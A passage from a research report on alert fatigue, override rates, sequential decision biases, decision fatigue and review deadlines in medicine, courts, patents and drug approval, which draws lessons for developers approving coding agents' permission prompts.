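Laboratory evidence also suggests that false alarms are especially harmful. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a warning sound that was right 80% of the time helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when its only errors were in timing. When the errors included false alarms, the sound didn't help, though the frequency of hazards also differed in that experiment, which may have contributed.

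Clinicians do respond to some alerts. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a small trial of alerts about blood thinners. The team wrote alerts only where experts clearly agreed on the right prescription, and tested them with users beforehand. Prescribers changed their order after 83 of 243 alerts (34%). Browser users also heeded the more accurate kinds of warning more often. Changing an alert's colour or typeface would not make it more accurate, and one of the Australian doctors said that after an alert appears 20 times in a day, people stop paying attention "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple".

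### Whether an override is a mistake

In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the study. The most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

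One of these studies shows how little the override rate reveals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*, it covered more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient clinicians in the Boston area. Poly and colleagues give the results by type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
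| Dose or drug unsuited to kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug not advised at the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate of an existing drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but reviewers judged most of the allergy overrides appropriate and most of the kidney overrides inappropriate. Overall, they judged 53% of overrides appropriate, which leaves roughly 38,000 that were not.

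In other studies, the share of interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but each team wrote its own criteria, so some of this variation must come from the criteria.

Inappropriate overrides don't always harm patients. Légat and colleagues found only one study that measured the outcomes of overridden allergy alerts, and harm was infrequent. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that five of 44 studies of interaction alerts looked at patients' outcomes. But Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides raised the risk of harm from a drug sixfold.

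Clinicians sometimes override an alert because they plan to deal with the problem later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, and in 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They may not have done so, but these were plausible next steps.

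For these reasons, recent writers warn against treating override rates as a measure of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They point out that fatigue ought to produce similar override rates for every type of alert. In the Boston study, the rates varied by type, and clinicians overrode interaction alerts far less often than some other types, though often wrongly. They may have underestimated the danger of the interactions. If so, the hospital should explain the severity of an interaction more clearly, and cutting the number of alerts could remove useful ones.

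Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet. Newton and colleagues add that clinicians may dismiss an alert quickly because they know it well enough to recognize it efficiently, or slowly because it was hard to understand.

### What removing alerts achieved

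An obvious remedy for useless alerts is to switch them off. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant interaction alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen that much even if the pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully. Suppose they had been accepting 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that nobody ever accepted. They would then be accepting 70 of 500, an override rate of 86%. They would still have benefited from 500 fewer interruptions. To find out whether they also caught more problems, the hospital would have to count the useful alerts they accepted before and after the change.

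The gains elsewhere were limited too. The 2024 analysis that found an average override rate of 90% included systems that had already cut their alerts substantially.

Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had taken the drug before and presumably tolerated it. But if doctors were overriding alerts by reflex, an earlier dose shows only that someone clicked through an earlier alert, and the software would need to check that the patient came to no harm. An agent that stops asking about a command because the user has approved it before likewise assumes that the earlier approval shows the command is safe.

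Some researchers have trained software to predict which alerts doctors will override, so that it can hide those alerts. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* reports an accuracy of 91% to 96% for one such method. Where doctors override 90% of alerts, though, a program that always predicted an override would be right 90% of the time. The method also learns to repeat doctors' mistakes, so if it were trained on the Boston data, it would hide many of the kidney alerts that clinicians were wrong to ignore. Asking doctors which alerts are safe to remove doesn't fully solve the problem, because they disagree.

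Hospitals can also be slow to remove alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that an alert counted as successful if it worked as designed, whatever its acceptance rate or effect on patients. They admitted they had too many alerts but seldom changed or removed one.

### Blocking the order

A hospital can make an alert much harder to dismiss instead of making alerts rarer. A hard stop blocks the order outright. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues had published the trial in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking the two together makes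 bleeding much more likely.

Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. For half of them, the software blocked an order for one drug if the patient was already taking the other. To override the block, they had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other half worked under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them of the risk.

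The block made clinicians more likely to abandon an order. Clinicians did not place the order again within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the other group that would have triggered the block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then weakened, though the groups still differed at the end. Even a warning that stops the work can lose its effect as people get used to it or learn to get around it.

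But the block also stopped treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it for prevention. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial early because of these four cases, although the researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays. Penn Medicine reports that the same board at first refused to approve the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

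Four of the 52 patients in that group whose orders set off the block, or about one in 13, went without something they needed. The trial's measure of success hid this problem because it counted every order that a clinician didn't repeat within ten minutes as a desired response, even if the order should have gone ahead. In plan-review terms, it counted false rejections as harm caught. The researchers found the delays only because they checked for them separately each month. The trial didn't establish how many patients the block saved from bleeding, so it can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

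When some alerts block an action, people also take the ones they can dismiss less seriously. One of the Australian doctors reasoned that if an alert were important, "there wouldn't be a not now button". Users of coding agents may likewise assume that a prompt they can dismiss with one key is unimportant.

For agents, an outright block makes most sense for actions that are almost never right, such as deleting the user's whole home directory. Users sometimes want to delete a folder outside the project, so a block there needs a quick and obvious way to override it. Wrongly blocking a cleanup usually delays the user by minutes, but the same block during an emergency repair to a live system could prolong the outage.

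## How earlier decisions influence the next one

A doctor who has overridden a reminder once often has a good reason to override it again for the same patient. But unrelated earlier cases can also influence people's decisions. A developer might judge a request to delete a cache folder differently after just refusing something else, or after approving sixty requests in a row, although neither changes what the deletion would do.

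People may swing away from their last answer, so that an approval makes a refusal more likely next time. They may be pulled towards it, so that an approval makes another approval more likely. Or their answers may drift as the number of decisions grows, whatever the last answer was. There is good evidence of the swing among professionals at work. The drift, usually called "decision fatigue", is better known but much more disputed.

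### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, measured how much the chance of a yes changed when the previous answer was yes rather than no. If cases come in random order, one case gives no information about the next, so the previous answer should make no difference.

Their asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 American judges between 1985 and 2013. Each immigration court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order they were filed. A wave of strong applications could still reach a whole court at once, so the analysis controlled for recent rulings by other judges in the same court.

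The loan data come from an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran in India, in which 188 loan officers reviewed real applications in random order, six at a time. Banks had already processed these applications, and the researchers knew which loans had gone bad or been turned down, so they could mark each decision right or wrong.

When a batter doesn't swing at a baseball pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through a set zone and a ball if it missed. These pitches don't come in random order, but a tracking system recorded the precise location of 1.5 million of them, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches that had landed in the same place. The table counts a strike as a yes.

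| Decisions | Chance of a yes after one yes instead of one no | Chance of a yes after two yeses instead of two noes |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, all judges | −0.5 points | not reported |
| Asylum, most comparable cases | −3.3 | −5.5 |
| Loans, flat pay | −8.1 | not reported |
| Loans, all pay schemes | not reported | −7.5 |
| Umpires, all calls | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Umpires, uninterrupted calls | −1.5 | −2.1 |
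| Umpires, borderline pitches | −3.5 | −4.8 |

Each of the most comparable asylum cases followed another on the same day, and both applicants had reached court the same way, either by applying themselves or after the government moved to deport them. This row also leaves out judges who granted or refused nearly everyone in that category.

A run of identical decisions pushed the next one further toward the opposite answer, but most of the effect came from the latest decision. Across all umpires' calls, compared with calls after two balls, a strike was 1.0 percentage points less likely after a ball and then a strike, and 1.3 percentage points less likely after two strikes.

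Chen and colleagues also worked out how many decisions the swing reversed. If *b* is the drop after a yes and *a* is the usual share of yes answers, the share of reversed decisions is

2 × *b* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

The formula gives 1.6% for the comparable asylum cases, 2.6% for loan officers on flat pay, and about 0.6% for umpires' uninterrupted calls. It gives 9% for flat-pay officers who usually approved between 30% and 70% of loans, because they were 22.5 points less likely to approve a loan after approving one.

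### What makes the swing smaller

Paying loan officers for accuracy nearly removed the effect of their previous decision on the next one. On flat pay, they earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a refusal. Under a stronger scheme, they earned nothing for approving a bad loan and 10 rupees for a refusal. Under the strongest, they earned 50 rupees for approving a good loan and lost 100 for approving a bad one. The effect was indistinguishable from zero under both stricter schemes. Among officers with middling approval rates, it fell from 22.5 percentage points to about 5.

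Most batches in the experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a bad loan was slightly more likely after a good one. An officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate between approving and rejecting. But the experimenters had told the officers that the files were drawn at random. The officers on the stricter schemes, who had the most to gain from noticing the pattern, also alternated least.

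More time between decisions also reduced the swing. Among asylum judges, it was about twice as large when the previous case was on the same day as when it was on the day before, though that difference could be chance. Among umpires, it was clearly larger when the two calls were on consecutive pitches.

The swing shrank most when people had better evidence about the current case. It was 3.5 points on pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 on obvious ones. Loan officers who spent longer on a file also showed a smaller swing, but they chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not be the cause. The swing was about 1.6 points for judges with more than eight years' experience and 4.8 for newer judges. It was roughly three times as large when two successive applicants came from the same country as when they came from different ones.

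Permission prompts lack most of these protections. The requests look alike and come seconds apart, and the text often leaves the reader unsure what the command will do.

### Explanations for the swing

Chen and colleagues prefer to explain this by the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of equal outcomes is unlikely to continue even when each outcome is independent. They adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which a person imagines that cases come from a small urn and are not put back after being drawn. Suppose a judge imagines ten cases, five of them deserving. After one grant, the judge expects a 44% chance that the next case is deserving (four of the remaining nine). After two grants, the judge expects a 37.5% chance (three of eight), although the true chance is still 50%.

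The judge then combines this expectation with the evidence in the case. When that evidence is strong, the expectation has little influence, which would explain why umpires' earlier calls hardly affected their calls on obvious pitches. Experienced judges might believe in the fallacy as firmly as new ones but read the cases better.

A rival explanation is contrast, in which an average application looks weak after a very strong one. The gambler's fallacy acts before the person sees the next case and contrast acts afterwards, so records of decisions alone can't fully separate them. If contrast were the cause, the quality of the previous case should matter as well as the decision on it. In the asylum and loan data it did not reliably matter, but the measures of quality were rough. Umpires' calls did swing slightly more after an obvious strike, which is consistent with contrast. Chen and Nagarathinam,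 in *The Relativity of Racial Perception*, report a small contrast effect of another kind in American asylum courts, where judges were slightly more likely to deny asylum the more an applicant's skin tone differed from that of the previous applicant.

Quotas fit the data less well. A judge with a private limit on grants should respond to how many recent applicants succeeded, but not to their order. Yet judges who had granted one of their last two cases were less likely to grant the next if they had granted the second of the two rather than the first. Loan officers did not show this pattern. If anything, they were less likely to approve the next application if they had approved the first of the two, though the sample was small and the difference nearly disappeared among officers with moderate approval rates.

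A wish to be fair to both teams also doesn't explain the umpires' calls. An umpire making up for a mistake should lean most toward the opposite call after a wrong call, but the shift was 1.8 points after correct calls and 0.7 after wrong ones. Some people may alternate their decisions to look balanced to others who believe in the gambler's fallacy, but this can't explain the loan experiment, because the officers' employers learned only their overall accuracy.

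### When people repeat their last answer

Psychologists who study perception call the opposite tendency serial dependence. In a typical experiment, people see a series of tilted patterns and report the angle of each, and their reports lean towards the angle they saw just before. This effect is strongest when the two patterns are similar and only seconds apart. One common interpretation is that the world seldom changes much from one moment to the next, so slightly averaging the current view with recent ones makes perception steadier.

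Ruling on a case is very different from estimating an angle, and the evidence that earlier decisions influence the next one is weaker for real rulings. In the Israeli parole hearings described below, a judge who had granted every request so far that day had about 2.6 times the odds of granting the next one as a judge who had granted none. That figure is calculated from the estimates in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011). *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) also found that a grant was more likely after a previous grant. But if similar prisoners tend to come up together, an unbiased judge would produce the same pattern.

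Whether earlier approvals make the next one more or less likely seems to depend partly on what people believe about the sequence. After several approvals, someone who thinks the cases are independent and expects a mixture of answers may feel that a refusal is due. Someone who thinks good cases come in streaks will expect another good one, as basketball fans who believe in the "hot hand" expect a player who has just scored to score again. The second belief is often correct for an agent's requests, because they come from one program working on one task. If the agent has understood the task, its next request is probably fine, but if it has misread the task, several bad requests may follow.

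The habit of pressing yes also favours repetition at a permission prompt, whereas an umpire has to make a fresh call in either case.

### The parole study and decision fatigue

*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. The most famous evidence is a parole study by Danziger and colleagues, who collected 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch.

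Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each meal, but the rate fell to nearly zero by the end of each session. Refusing appeared to be easier, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and grants took 7.4, and the written decisions for refusals were about half as long. The researchers suggested that tired judges were leaving prisoners where they were. The number of cases since the break predicted rulings better than the minutes that had passed, but the two rise together, so the data can't firmly separate their effects.

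All this depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because cases were heard in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, the lawyers couldn't see the hearings, and judges decided when to eat without knowing the details of the next case.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and disputed the fatigue explanation. They reported that boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, prisoners with a lawyer succeeded 35% of the time and those without one 15%. Putting those without a lawyer last would produce a downward trend even without fatigue, but it can't easily explain the whole trend. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one had none, the success rate would fall by only 20 points.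 Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained after they allowed for lawyers, but did not report how much smaller it became.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found a subtler problem by simulating a judge who makes no errors and never tires. The judge hears 10,000 cases in random order, in sessions of about an hour, and 36% of the cases deserve a grant. Grants take longer, as in the real data. If the next case looks too long to finish in the time left, the judge takes the break first.

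In the simulation, when five minutes remain before a break, only 12% of the cases that deserve a grant are short enough to start, compared with 46% of the others. As a result, about 13% of the cases short enough to start end in a grant, compared with 36% of all cases. The longer cases wait until after the break, which raises the grant rate at the start of the next session and makes the simulated judge's record look much like a tired judge's.

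The time-management explanation requires judges to have some way of guessing a case's length, such as the thickness of the file. In Glöckner's basic simulation, the fall in favourable rulings disappeared when judges had no such foresight. A fall of about 15 points returned when he made neighbouring rulings slightly similar and dropped the last 5% of cases, as the original study had. Time management could therefore explain a fall of between 15 and 45 points, but not the whole drop, nor why the rate of favourable rulings started the day as high as 65%. Glöckner also doubted that mental depletion, which the original study had tentatively proposed as the cause, could have such a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested depletion on 2,142 people, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which could be zero.

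Meier and colleagues returned to the same parole system with 804 newly collected rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The grant rate fell from about 60% to about 30% within a session, a smaller but still large drop. The drop didn't appear to depend on whether the prisoner had a lawyer, and tests of Glöckner's explanation found little support for it. Officials told the researchers that the prison service had set the order of cases at random. Two members of the team had also worked on the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. The size of the drop is now more believable, but its cause is as uncertain as before, since hunger and mood could also change between meals.

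### Evidence from other workplaces

Judges can also become more lenient as the day goes on. Meier and colleagues note that other researchers found American asylum judges to be harsher on earlier applicants. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues point out that such order effects occur even where fatigue is unlikely, and suggest that judges want to be, or to appear, consistent. Judges may also come to favour whichever side is more likely to challenge a ruling. Fatigue would not easily explain why judges grant more requests over time if granting is the harder decision.

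Much of the other support comes from medicine. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare. One of the other ten examined about 606,000 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts when they issued many forecasts in a day.

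These results are consistent with fatigue, but patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, and days with many forecasts may also be days with difficult news. Researchers who search old records for a downward trend also have many ways to define one. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied professionals' judgments at a national telephone service that advises callers on what care they need. They chose the service as a suitable place to look for decision fatigue, and found no evidence of it.

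One null result from a telephone service doesn't settle what happens elsewhere, but the general claim that each decision uses up some of a person's ability to make the next now has only weak support. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) objects to using the "hungry judge" parole study as a reason to bring AI into the courts. The study is an equally poor reason to hand permission prompts to a classifier. Direct tests of reviewers provide much better evidence for doing that.

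### The sixty-first request

Suppose a developer starts out believing that one in a hundred of an agent's requests is harmful, then approves 60 in a row, all harmless as far as they know. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy may treat the requests as a fixed set of 100 that contains one harmful request. That request would have to be among the remaining 40, so the chance that the next one is harmful seems to have risen from 1% to 2.5%. Someone who learns from experience would lower their estimate instead. If their starting belief carried as much weight as having seen one harmful request in 100, their estimate would now be one in 160, or about 0.6%. If the developer knew for certain that the rate was 1% and that each request was independent, the estimate would stay at 1%.

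The explanations also differ in what should happen after a refusal or a break:

| Explanation | Request 61 after 60 approvals | Next request after one refusal | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Readier to refuse | Readier to approve | Effect shrinks |
| Contrast | Depends on how risky request 60 looked | A milder risk looks acceptable | Effect probably shrinks |
| Pull towards the last answer | Readier to approve, but little more than after a few approvals | Readier to refuse | Effect probably shrinks |
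| Decision fatigue | Readier to approve, and more so with each request | Little change | Care returns |
| Learned belief that harm is rare | Readier to approve, and more so with each request | More careful for a long time, if the harm was real | Little change |

The row on fatigue assumes that approving is the easier answer, as it usually is at a permission prompt. In the parole hearings, refusing was easier, so fatigue would make a judge stricter but a developer more lenient. Habituation would produce the same pattern in this table as fatigue, and changing the look of the prompt is the better way to tell them apart.

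Anthropic's finding that testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts counts against the gambler's fallacy as the main influence, because the fallacy should have made them more suspicious. The formula for reversed decisions also suggests a small role. If people who approve 97% of prompts showed the same 3.3-point swing as the asylum judges, it would reverse about 0.2% of their answers. For plans, which people approve 61% of the time, it would reverse about 1.6%. A recent rejection may therefore be more likely to make developers accept a bad plan than a bad command, although the longer gap between plans should weaken the effect.

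An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing half of the reviewers an obviously harmful command as request 60 and the other half an ordinary one, then giving everyone the same borderline deletion as request 61. If the reviewers who had just refused the harmful command were more lenient, their judgments would be moving away from their last answer. Varying how alarming request 60 was would help to distinguish contrast from the simple form of the gambler's fallacy. If those reviewers were stricter, the cause could be a pull towards their last answer or a new belief that harm is common. A second borderline request twenty prompts later would help to show which, since a pull should have faded by then. The experiment would also need some harmless requests in the same positions to count false rejections.

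Vendors' logs already record the order of requests and answers and the gaps between them, but they are weak evidence of how earlier decisions influence the next one. An agent's bad requests tend to come in clusters, and users choose when to take breaks. A developer who stops for coffee when a long, complicated request appears will answer it refreshed, as the first request after the break, and the break will look more useful in the log than it was.

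## Review deadlines in patent examination and drug approval

Institutions limit how long patent examiners and drug regulators may take on a review, whereas a developer who is tired of an agent's requests can usually postpone the next one. Examiners and regulators are experts who spend hours or months on a case, so they should cope with time pressure better than a developer facing a prompt. The limits have also changed at known times, which lets researchers compare decisions made with more and less time.

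### How the US patent office allots time

An applicant for a US patent files a description of the invention and a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. A supervisor assigns the application, normally at random, to one of eight to fifteen examiners who specialise in that technology. The examiner searches earlier patents and publications, called the prior art, to decide whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field.

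Patent law favours approval. An examiner must grant a patent unless they can set out a reason for refusing it, and granting it takes almost no justification. Of the reasons for refusal, obviousness takes the most work to establish, because the examiner has to find an earlier document that covers part of the invention and others that cover the rest, then argue that a skilled person would have combined them.

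Frakes and Wasserman (2017) report in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that examiners get an average of 19 hours to read an application, search for prior art, write a decision and respond to any arguments from the applicant. The patent office sets the allowance by technology and by the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale (GS). Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%, so an examiner at GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7 for the same application.

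### What examiners did with less time

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, using more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would prove little, because the people who reach high grades may always have been more inclined to grant patents. The researchers could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience because examiners are promoted on different schedules, and many spend years at one grade. Random assignment also made it unlikely that promoted examiners were getting better applications.

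| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
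| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Within a grade, the grant rate eventually fell, then jumped at the next promotion. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five points below its level on arrival. This suggests that experience didn't make examiners more lenient, since the rate should then have kept climbing. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because salaries rise in steps within a grade without any cut in review time.

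Examiners also seem to have searched less. Obviousness made up about 45% of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. The share of cited prior art that came from the examiner instead of the applicant fell by 2 to 5 points. That citation share is a crude measure of searching because it covers only applications that ended in a patent.

To judge whether the extra patents were mistakes, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Both foreign offices accepted 44% of these inventions. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

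That fall suggests that most of the extra patents were weak. Suppose, for illustration, that an examiner grants 60 of 100 applications at GS-7 and 70 at GS-14, and that 49% of the GS-7 patents succeed in both foreign offices. The estimated 7-point fall would lower that share to 42% at GS-14. About 29 patents would then succeed abroad at either grade, so none of the ten extra patents would. The estimate could be off by 4 points in either direction, and if the true fall were 3 points, about three of the ten would succeed.

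The main rival explanation is that supervision loosened as examiners were promoted. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign decisions without a superior's approval, and supervisors may have relaxed informally before that. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell more than any other kind, which fits a shortage of time. But examiners who were slacking would probably also drop these rejections first, because they take the most work. The decline in grants between promotions is better evidence of time pressure, since supervisors are unlikely to have relaxed suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tightened again.

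Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner gets would cut the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. Their estimate uses the larger set of effects in the table, so the true reduction may be much smaller.

Refusing the cleanup command takes similar work, because the reason to refuse lies outside the command's text, and a developer who stops looking too soon won't find it. This can happen without an imposed deadline. Someone who used to supervise one agent and now supervises four has a quarter of the time for each plan. The size of the effect may be very different for a reviewer who has seconds instead of hours, but the examiners were affected despite their training and experience.

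### Work bunched before the quota deadline

The patent office checks examiners' output every two weeks and at the end of each quarter. In *Procrastination in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) found that examiners finished nearly half of their first substantive reports immediately before a deadline. This clustering increased sharply when examiners began working from home. In the published version, *Procrastination at the Patent Office?* (2020), they caution that a late rush doesn't by itself prove procrastination.

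Frakes and Wasserman found that the main harm was delay, and they attribute nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the patent office's backlog to procrastination. Reports that examiners rushed out at the deadline needed more revision in later rounds. Those rounds let examiners repair hasty work, but a developer who hastily approves a deletion can't reverse it without a backup.

Frakes and Wasserman point out in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* that a quota with a deadline lets people spend longer on a hard case and make up the time on an easy one. A continuous incentive spreads the pressure evenly and discourages last-minute work, but it may lose some of that flexibility.

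### Patent examination time since 2019

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since given some examiners more time and later asked for more output. From October 2019, it gave extra time to the examiners who had the least, and it planned further increases for October 2020. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), the standard allowance for a GS-12 examiner is now about 19 to 35 hours per application, depending on the technology. For other grades, USPTO divides the GS-12 hours by a factor set for each grade, so an application allotted 19 hours at GS-12 gets 27 hours at GS-7 (a factor of 0.7) and 14 hours at GS-14 (1.35).

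In October 2025 the patent office raised the output it requires for a satisfactory rating from 95% to 100% of the target. It also raised the factor for GS-15, the top grade, from 1.35 to 1.45. A GS-15 examiner who had just met the old standard now has to do 13% more work in the same hours, which leaves about 12% less time per application. A typical promotion in the 2017 study reduced time per application by as much.

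The office tightened its checks at the same time. Supervisors must now examine at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two, and look over every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out. Quality and output now each count for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%. More supervision might offset some of the lost time, although supervisors' hours are also limited.

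*As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit for Congress published before the increase in production goals, drew on focus groups with nearly 50 examiners, who said they put output ahead of quality.

Examiners also lost their automatic hour for each interview with an applicant. They now get one hour of interview time per new or refiled application, and a supervisor has to authorise time for a second interview. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026), the office has since assured lawyers that second interviews remain available. No one has yet published grant rates that would show the effect of the new rules.

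### The drug review clock

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no fixed deadline for deciding on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then let the agency charge companies for reviews and hire staff with the money. In return, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy, and twelve months for the rest. Congress shortened the twelve months to ten in 1997. The agency risked losing fees that paid for its staff if it missed its targets, but it had less reason to hurry a drug that had already missed its deadline.

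Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, measured how review deadlines affected the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For each month, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still under review. Under the deadlines, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped about twelvefold. The deadlines almost certainly caused this pattern, because there was no such peak before them, and the peak for standard drugs moved from month twelve to month ten when Congress changed the deadline.

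Whether the deadlines also made drugs less safe is more contentious. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. The share for other drugs was 3%.

The FDA disputed the data. Its deputy drugs director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency's own numbers were "considerably different", according to the IN VIVO Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008). He also said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, drugs approved at other times would be a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

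Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data that summer. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings and said that the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the new figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so moving a few of them from one group to the other would noticeably change the result. The corrected data also put only 28% of drugs near a deadline, so the two sides must have sorted approvals differently.

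In the 2012 follow-up, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The follow-up covered 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, most of which must also have been in the earlier data, so it isn't an independent test. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease and the drug's novelty, but drugs that raise difficult questions may still take longer to review and so be approved nearer the deadline.

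Researchers suspect that rushing a drug review causes harm in the last stage, when the agency settles the drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. Something similar could happen when a developer reviews an AI's plan for a cleanup job that would delete `build/`, `tmp/` and `../shared/`. The best answer is to approve the plan but leave `../shared/` alone, and a developer in a hurry may never work out that change.

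### Approvals at the end of the month and year

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected approvals since 1980 from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American approvals were also 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than in other ten-day periods. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

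Formal targets don't explain this pattern. Each application has its own deadline, which can fall at any time of year, and the FDA's fiscal year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before a new period starts.

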